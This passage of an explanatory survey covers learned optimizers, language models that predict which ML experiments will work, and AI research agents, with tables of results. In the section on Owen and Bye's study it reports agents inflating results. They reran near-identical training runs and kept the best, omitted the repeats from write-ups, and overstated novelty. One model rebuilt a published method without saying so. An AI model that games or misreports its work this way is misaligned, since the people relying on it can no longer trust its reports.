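Between the smallest and largest models, the best step size fell by a factor of about 23 for Celo2 and 99 for AdamW. Other things changed too, such as the amount of data per step, so size may not be the only cause. Still, an optimizer that had learned its step size on tiny image models would have had little chance of getting these values right. The relation between the network's inputs and the right step size drifts, in the first section's sense, as models grow, apparently much more than the relation between its inputs and a good direction. Celo2 therefore learns only the direction, and the user measures which step size works best on the new task.

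Tests on the 30-million-parameter model support this account. The loss was 3.81 with normalized updates and 3.96 without. Normalizing only when using the optimizer, not while training it, gave 3.99, so the network has to be trained with normalization too. Restoring the magnitude output raised the loss to 3.90. Leaving out the random rescaling raised it the most, to 4.42.

However, Celo2 brings back the need for tuning. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes and three values of weight decay (how strongly to shrink the weights) for it on the language models. VeLO ran in its default mode, without tuning, so Celo2's win over it partly reflects the extra tuning. The comparison with AdamW is fairer, because AdamW's settings came partly from earlier searches with larger budgets.

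### Longer runs

Celo2's inner runs lasted at most 2,000 steps. Under its sampling scheme, every run covered the first 100 steps, but only about 23% got past step 1,000. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that this wastes compute, because once an optimizer has learned to handle the early steps, starting again from random weights mostly repeats what it already knows. It then gets too little practice on later steps, where small errors have built up.

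Their method, published in July, saves each inner run at the point where its loss was lowest, just before it stalled or went wrong. The next run resumes from such a point 80% of the time. On its own, this made training unstable because the optimizer faced the hardest situations too early in its training. So the optimizer starts by imitating a hand-designed rule, and the method gradually shifts the weight from imitation to reducing the loss. Matching the direction of the rule's update mattered more than matching its size. The procedure takes less than seven GPU-hours.

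The table gives accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs after 50,000 steps for two kinds of image model.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, with the long-run method | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with the long-run method | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple optimizer, which works on each weight separately, gained a great deal. Celo2 gained about half a point or less, which suggests that its normalized updates had already prevented most failures on long runs. The learned optimizers also needed more heavily altered training images than AdamW did to avoid overfitting, so swapping the optimizer and keeping the rest of the recipe would have given worse results.

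Choosing the 80% figure exposed a problem with selecting learned optimizers on small tasks. Resuming 10% of the time gave the lowest loss on a test with 32 × 32 pixel images, but resuming more often worked better on a language model with 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues sensibly used the language model to make the final choice, so their good result on that model is not a fully independent test.

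### Hand-designed rules as competitors

The strongest rival to these systems is Muon, a hand-designed rule from 2024. It takes a running average of a layer's gradients and adjusts that average so that the update moves the layer about equally far in every direction, including directions the gradients rarely point in. Celo2 applies Muon's adjustment to the output of its small network. It also uses Adam for some of a model's parameters, including the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word).

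One comparison on the 124-million-parameter language model isolates what the learned part adds. Moudgil and colleagues ran a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in using the small network's output where Muon uses the running average. Its final loss was 3.35588, against 3.35636 for Muon. The difference of about 0.01% is too small to count as an advantage without repeated runs. The standard version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.36785. It is remarkable that a network trained on tiny pictures can match a rule designed by experts, but most of the performance here came from the parts that people designed.

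The long-run method did better against Muon on small models, winning at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon won at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed rules. They trained their optimizers on only four tiny image tasks and expect that larger-scale training, or using a formula to adjust the updates to the model's size, would help. Their best version of Celo2 also learned by imitating Muon, so progress in hand-designed rules can improve learned ones.

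Even 1.3 billion parameters is small for 2026, since the full version of GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Moudgil and colleagues also trained their largest model on only half the usual amount of text for its size because they lacked the computing power for more. Celo2 uses more memory than Adam because it stores about five numbers per parameter during training instead of three, and its adjustment step made training take about 1.3 times as long.

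Neither paper from 2026 reports that a company has used a learned optimizer to train a frontier model. Moudgil and colleagues say practical adoption is limited and hope their approach will eventually be good enough to train such models directly. Huang and colleagues say hand-designed rules dominate in practice. Developers have good reason to be cautious, since testing an optimizer at full scale takes as much compute as the training run it is supposed to improve. They have to decide based on results from smaller models, and in the one comparison with Muon that covers several sizes, the learned optimizer lost its lead at the largest.

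## Can language models predict which machine learning ideas will work?

Most ideas in machine learning, such as a new optimizer, are much easier to propose than to test. Outcome prediction means estimating the result of an experiment before running it. A predictor doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If one idea in ten works and a team can test ten out of a hundred, choosing at random finds one success on average. A predictor that doubles the success rate among the chosen ideas finds two.

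### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can learn from past papers to predict which research ideas will work. Each example describes a research goal and two methods without their results, and the model predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks. Both methods come from the results tables of one conference paper, because results from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the methods, such as the settings used. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

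They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 past pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ended. Accuracy rose from about 52% before fine-tuning to 77% after. With this many pairs, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

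The model learned from the outcomes but not from its own explanations of them. When the researchers fine-tuned it on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer, its accuracy was 48%. The search tool helped only when it summarised whole papers. On a sample of 600 pairs, whole-paper summaries raised the untuned model's accuracy from 42% to 53%, while summaries based on abstracts lowered it to 39% and biased the model towards older ideas.

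The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference of seven pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27 correct pairs (60%).

The experts' votes reflected little shared knowledge. On average, an expert agreed with the majority on 75% of the pairs, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the result is weak evidence of what a researcher could predict after weeks of work on a problem.

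### Answers that depend on the order

Language models often pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about every pair of ideas in both orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Under this rule, a model that picks at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first option scores zero. A model that picks an idea at random but picks the same one in both orders scores 50% on average.

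GPT-4.1's score of 52% before fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret. If it gave the same answer in both orders for 70% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on 74% of those, and guessing at random on the rest would have raised its accuracy to 67%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from learning to ignore the order.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a later study, shows how large this effect can be. Mule and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models on pairs from public leaderboards. Their untuned Qwen3 model scored 2.7% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, far below random guessing, so it must have been choosing mostly by position. After training on the leaderboard pairs, versions of it scored between 56% and 67%. The training did transfer to data another team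 had collected, but the rise from 2.7% greatly overstates how much the model learned about research.

### Failures that nobody published

Published papers are a biased sample of the ideas people have tried. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and only four reported doing worse. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 79% of the claims of success relied on weak baselines, so some of the published wins are doubtful.

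The same paper describes a comparison from psychology that suggests how many failures are missing from published research. Some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its result. Of 71 such studies, 44% had positive results, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier questions when publication is certain, which could explain part of the gap.

This bias can raise a predictor's accuracy on a test and lower it in use. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas and 200 of them beat the standard method. If they publish all 200 successes and 10 of the failures, 95% of the published ideas work. A predictor that always favours the new idea is right 95% of the time on the published ideas but only 20% of the time on all 1,000. This is label shift if the published successes are typical of all successes and the published failures are typical of all failures.

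A model tested on pairs from papers could therefore score well by recognising which method was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked their system for such shortcuts. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They also had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, such as how specialised an idea is. Across the 289 features they tested, accuracy averaged 81% when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't. These results suggest that no single shortcut explains most of the system's success, though Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it relies on misleading features.

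Models may learn similar habits from leaderboards, because new entries often improve on older ones. One of Mule and colleagues' models, trained with rewards for correct answers, sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent," although the descriptions contained no dates. On the easiest pairs, most of their models were also more accurate when the newer idea had won.

The best check is to use unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Other researchers had already implemented all of them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues' prediction system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline. After they removed ties, 33 pairs of idea and baseline remained, and the system was right on 21 (63.6%).

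The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from random guessing and the 77% that the system achieved on published pairs. Random guessing would get 21 or more of the 33 pairs right about 8% of the time. It may also be too weak a comparison, because if 20 of the 33 ideas had lost to their baselines, always predicting failure would have scored 61%. The test is too small to show whether the system's skill carries over to unpublished ideas.

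### Predicting the size of an effect

Another way to avoid publication bias is to run every idea and keep all the results. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used programs that AI agents had written for 26 tasks based on competitions from the website Kaggle. They asked language models which program in each of 18,438 pairs had scored higher. The better of two models was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse at ranking whole lists of programs, where its rank correlation with the true order was about 0.23. The other model was more accurate about traditional algorithms (62%) than about modern ones (58%).

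A choice between two options also doesn't show how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the actual score. They took eight old Kaggle tasks, including identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, and started each from a mediocre solution. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes. To vary the outcomes, the researchers requested that half the changes make the score worse but still be ones a competent researcher might suggest. Five models then read the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

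The results cover only 269 ideas because some runs failed and some predictions were unusable. The researchers measured each change in standard deviations of all the changes on that task. R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes and runs from 0 to 1. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one unit. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is how much the actual change rises, on average, when the predicted change rises by one unit.

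| Model | R² | Direction right | Slope | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The best model explained about half of the variance in outcomes. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea that model ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the truly best idea would. For the weakest model, the figure is 36%.

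The models' predictions were too extreme given how much the models knew. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all the models underestimate large effects. When the actual change was two units, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should also underestimate large effects. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two equally variable parts, and the forecaster can see only one of them. The best prediction is the visible part alone, which gives an R² of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. An ideal forecaster with Claude Opus 5.5's R² would have a slope of 0.49, but Claude Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61. The last column also shows that for every unit of change Claude Opus 5.5 predicted, only about 0.8 occurred.

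The 82% accuracy on direction is also less impressive than it sounds, because the models that proposed the changes had been told whether to help or harm the score, and they succeeded roughly three-quarters of the time. A predictor that could only tell which ideas were meant to harm the score would therefore do nearly as well as the best model. In ordinary research every idea is meant to help, so the outcomes vary less and are probably harder to tell apart. Even so, ideas meant to help often don't. When asked for improvements, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 only 52%.

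Accuracy varied widely by task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so if the true R² were 0.49, chance alone could produce a measured R² anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The extremes are too far apart for chance to explain all of the variation. A team with a new task can't know in advance how accurate the predictions will be.

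Claude Opus 5.5 closely predicted the effect of one idea but got the direction wrong for another. In a task about requests for free pizza, one idea was to add a column giving the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. The column's name suggests that it nearly reveals the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 units and Kimi K3 predicted a loss. The score rose by 2.75. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty on large weights, expecting it to do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29 units, but the score rose by 1.00.

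Each idea was run only once, so some of the unexplained variance is random variation between training runs, which nobody could predict. On the other hand, all eight competitions are old and have public leaderboards, so the models' training data may include which tricks worked. If so, the models were partly recalling outcomes, and the results overstate how well they would predict on a new task.

### Adding records of past experiments

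Bansal and colleagues deliberately gave the models no earlier results to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such results help. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, which took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Six settings involved training small language models from scratch, two involved training existing models further, and one involved making a model run faster. Each setting had a fixed starting recipe, and each record described a change to that recipe and the resulting gain or loss.

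The researchers put the records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the effect of changes it had not seen. They compared it with two simple statistical methods that used the same records: ridge regression and a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains.

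| Method | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The columns can't be compared because the first averages over five varied settings and the second over five ways of training small language models. Both simple methods beat the language model without records in the first column but did far worse than it in the second. Similar wording predicted a change's effect well within one setting, but not across settings.

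Records from the same setting helped in all five cases. Records from other settings raised the correlation in all five target settings, by 0.06 to 0.15, but this gain is less certain because the margin of error included zero in two settings. These records improved the ranking more than the predicted amounts. The average error fell by only about 7%, and in one setting it rose.

Records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one setting. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning raised the R² of a later Anthropic model from 0.35 to 0.49, which suggests that longer reasoning helps more on some kinds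 of experiment than on others.

To test whether better predictions lead to better choices, the researchers had each method pick three of 16 changes and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. For the small language models, using records from other settings cut this shortfall by 52%, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte (the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better). That reduction is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe, which had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006, so a team would have trouble detecting it in a single run.

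Still, scoring 16 changes cost only about $6, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment, so an agent that runs experiments in a loop can afford to use a predictor at every step.

### When a gain became a loss

In one case from Wang and colleagues' data, old records led to a wrong prediction. The task was to predict the effect of using a variant of Muon, the hand-designed optimizer from the previous section, in a setting called Nanochat. Most similar changes had helped in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbor method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. Instead, the variant made the result worse by 0.036, about six times the standard deviation between repeated Nanochat runs. Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, so the variant replaced a version that was working well.

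For a method that looks only at the proposed change, this is the kind of concept drift described in the first section, because the standard recipe already includes the technique. A predictor that also reads the starting recipe can detect this. Claude Opus 5 without any records predicted a loss of 0.035, which was almost exactly right. Across all the Nanochat changes, the nearest-neighbor method's rank correlation was −0.17, slightly worse than random ranking, while Claude Opus 5's was 0.57 without records and 0.71 with them.

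The example supports using a language model more than using records, since the accurate prediction came from general knowledge of optimizers. The model learned this from text written before its training ended, and a model trained only on text from before Muon existed would not have had that knowledge.

### What kind of change each test covers

These tests differ in how far the new cases are from the records that a predictor learned from.

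| Test | What changed | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, published pairs | Date, by up to about a year | Conferences, benchmarks and the bias towards positive results |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | No selection by publication | Period and general approach |
| Mule and colleagues, later leaderboards | Date, subject and difficulty | Type of source |
| Wang and colleagues, same setting | The proposed change | Starting model, recipe and measure |
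| Wang and colleagues, other settings | Starting model and recipe | Period, size and type of model |

Wen and colleagues' split by date is a proper replay test, but it covers a short period. Their paper appeared in June 2025, so the newest ideas were at most a year past the cutoff. Mostly the ideas themselves changed, which is covariate shift. The benchmarks and comparison methods had little time to change.

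Mule and colleagues' model became much less accurate when the subject, date and difficulty of the test pairs all changed together. On language tasks from the same years as its training data, the fine-tuned model scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, which had no special training, scored 61.1%. On 705 pairs from other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so fine-tuning no longer gave an advantage. Those pairs were also harder, because the researchers did not require a minimum gap between the two scores, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 15 points too. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the fall was due to date.

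Wang and colleagues moved records between settings, which is a stronger test of whether predictions hold when recipes change. But the settings were all small language models with about 100 to 190 million parameters, trained in broadly the same way and in the same period. Companies want to predict results in models thousands of times larger, and, as with learned optimizers, success at one size is weak evidence of success at another.

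### Has any test covered a change of paradigm?

A paradigm change is a change in what a field regards as the normal way to solve its problems. Around 2018 and 2019, for example, language researchers largely stopped building a separate network for each task and began adapting large pretrained models. Much of what they had learned about designing the old networks no longer mattered. No test here has such a change between its records and the cases to predict.

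The closest test is a side experiment in which Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research. The experiment can't separate the two, because GPT-3.5 is also a much weaker model than GPT-4.1.

Tests of whether models can predict what researchers will do next also cover short periods. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent papers on a topic and checked their ideas against papers from the following three to four months. When a small Qwen model used summaries of past work, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. But the Qwen model's ideas were also broader,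 and broader ideas are easier to match.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether a given advance would happen by a certain date, none of six models was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering no would have scored 57%. The models did about as badly on advances from before their training cutoffs, so outdated knowledge can't be the main reason. They were much better at choosing which of four approaches would lead to an advance, with GPT-5.4 right 79% of the time. Wu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether models can forecast changes of paradigm.

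Wu and colleagues also found that people did better than a model, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Human participants and GPT-4o used the same evidence to predict whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen. The participants were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. However, the participants answered after many of the advances had occurred, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the outcomes. GPT-4o was also an older model that had not been trained for the task.

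A longer record exists in biomedicine, where *Dyport* (Tyagin and Safro, 2024) tested six models that predict which pairs of concepts, such as a gene and a disease, researchers will link next. The models learned from abstracts published up to 2015. For each year from 2016 to 2022, they had to distinguish the real links that appeared that year from made-up ones. Every model's AUROC declined gradually over the seven years, which looks like the decay one would expect as a predictor ages.

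However, a second experiment suggests that the scores fell mainly because the later links were harder to predict, like the later portraits in the yearbook data, and not because the models were old. Tyagin and Safro retrained the best of the six models on abstracts up to 2020 and tested the old and new versions on links from 2021. The old version had an AUROC of 0.691 and the new one 0.695. By the measure of ageing from the suicide-risk study, the old model had lost only 2% of a fresh model's advantage over guessing.

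The comparison is encouraging for predictors of machine learning results only if machine learning changes as slowly as the links between genes and diseases. Biologists don't revise old links whenever a laboratory adopts a new method, but the value of a training technique depends on the rest of the recipe, as with Muon. Tyagin and Safro also found that the links that proved most important were the hardest to predict. They scored importance partly by citations and by how much a link helped to predict later ones. If the same holds in machine learning, a predictor will be least reliable about the ideas that change the field.

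A direct test would give a model only the research published before a known paradigm shift and ask it to compare the ideas that came next. But the models trained only on older text, such as the TiMaGPT series, are much too weak to judge research ideas.

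## Can AI agents that learned from past research do new research?

The predictors in the previous section judged other people's ideas. A research agent is a language model system that comes up with its own ideas, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. Most of its knowledge of research comes from papers and code written before its training ended, so it is also a strategy learned from past data. Unlike the bank's loan model, it can try something and see the result before it commits to an answer.

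### The research loop

A typical agent starts with a problem, a data set, a measure of success and a limit on computing time. It proposes changes to a program, selects one, runs it, interprets the result and repeats the process. If the task is to predict taxi fares, for example, the agent might propose adding the hour of the day as an input. It writes the code, trains the model and finds that the average error on held-out trips has fallen from $3.40 to $3.25, so it keeps the change and builds on it.

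An agent can propose an idea in minutes, but running the experiment can take days, so it usually has far more ideas than it can test. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose which ideas to test. It modifies an agent that keeps its programs in a branching tree. At each step, the original agent takes the program with the highest score so far, writes one changed version and runs it. The modified agent writes 15 changed versions, and a language model picks the one to run. The model compares two versions at a time in a knockout tournament of 14 comparisons, and it can also read earlier programs and their scores. In a second variant, the model runs pilot experiments with a five-minute limit before choosing, for example by training on part of the data.

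The researchers tested both variants on 20 tasks involving text or tables, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor per run. A score of 0 matches the worst agent observed on a task, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out. The scale is logarithmic, so the last column converts each score into accuracy on an invented task where the worst agent gets 50% and the best published result is 90%.

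| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score | Accuracy on the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 83.4% |
| A language model read them | 0.711 | 84.1% |
| The same, with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 84.5% |
| Ran them all and kept the best on validation data | 0.748 | 85.0% |
| Ran them all and kept the best on the hidden test | 0.759 | 85.3% |

Choosing between the candidates by reading them achieved 42% of the gain from running them all and choosing on validation data. Pilot experiments raised this to 70%. Running them all isn't practical, because the researchers counted only the chosen candidate's running time towards the 24 hours.

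The gains were modest. A randomly chosen run with either variant beat a randomly chosen run without it about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50%. The time saved was larger, since both variants reached the ordinary agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

The method also worked under conditions other than those the researchers developed it in. They had tuned it on 1,000 pairs of programs that older language models had written for image, video and audio tasks. On those pairs, individual models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time just by reading. With pilot experiments, accuracy was 79% with a five-minute limit and 84% with a four-hour limit. However, the shift in conditions was limited, because the new tasks came from the same benchmark and the researchers used the same kind of agent.

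The labels on those 1,000 pairs were also biased. A program counted as better if it, or any program built on it, eventually reached the higher test score. But the old agent always built on whichever program was ahead. Suppose program A scored 0.60 and program B scored 0.58. The agent might have built 20 more versions of A, one of which reached 0.75, and never returned to B. The label would favour A, even if B could have reached 0.80. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Foster and colleagues acknowledge the bias and base their main claims on the full 24-hour runs, where the labels had affected only the design of the method.

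### Using less compute than the experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well models design and interpret experiments, separately from how well they program. They wrote eight new machine learning tasks, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that no model could have learned the answers. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor.

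Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task. The experts worked through the same coding model with the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task was the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach it

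If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much compute as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 87% of the experts' compute down to 23%. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude from task to task. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

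A model that is twice as fast by this measure may be only slightly better. Suppose the expert's score is 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is 0.05 ahead throughout reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. This may explain why two measures of progress in the same study differ. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

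Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score before running it, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Each model read the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt, along with their scores. The researchers divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. If scores had changed by 0.02 on average and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5.

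Using the last score as the forecast gave an average scaled error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models have an error of roughly 0.41, about halfway between the two. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, so better predictions probably explain little of the recent jump in the compute multiplier.

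### Why quick, checkable tasks may flatter the models

On most TasteVal tasks, an agent gets an accurate score in under ten minutes, and the validation data closely match the hidden test. The agent can therefore make many guesses and keep those that work. Its knowledge of past research doesn't have to fit the new problem very well, because each experiment gives it a new result from that problem. Similarly, the bank's branch in the harvest town could soon correct a bad rule if it learned within minutes which seasonal workers would repay.

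Much real research lacks this kind of feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by making versions of four tasks in which they gave the model no validation data and did not tell it how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked on the original versions and would probably have done worse on these too.

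In nearly every run, the models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly built them from its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly, as one would expect when real conditions differ from the held-out data. Opus 5.0 more often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test.

Precise scoring also hides a weakness in how models interpret results. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This does little harm when scores are precise, but with noisy scores a model would often build on improvements that were only luck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an earlier automated loop in which the "improvements"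 included changes to the random seed.

The tasks did not require much invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few altered a component. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% altered a component. So TasteVal can't show whether people or models are better at inventing methods.

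### Matching a method the models had never seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested invention more directly through a kind of replay. The researchers chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

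On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones, although their own reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the scores. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method can appear to help. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both models also presented their methods as newer than they were. R&D World reported that OpenAI had already acknowledged cases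 of GPT-5.6 cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. Anyone using such an agent would have to check its work, which reduces the time it saves.

The test compares the agents with a single published success. We don't know how often a human team with the same 3,000 hours would find something as good. People presumably tried many ideas in this area that failed and were never published.

The results for newer models also show that agents have difficulty making a known idea work, as well as inventing a new one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too fell short.

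### Two rejected studies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in the data given to a pretrained model for tables. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's paper on personas got a 2 ("Reject") and its paper on distribution shift got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

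The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents struggled once those ideas failed. The agent working on distribution shift considered and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments on mostly artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of designing better experiments, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both had AI reviewers that raised many of the objections the human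 reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of distribution shift with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software OpenAI made for its own models. This agent did better in that it found a data set with a real shift, but most of the other problems recurred. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

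The results call for caution because the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the reviewers' main objections were to poor choices of data and faulty reasoning, which others can check in the material that Kirgis and colleagues released.

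### Improving a score and finding a new method

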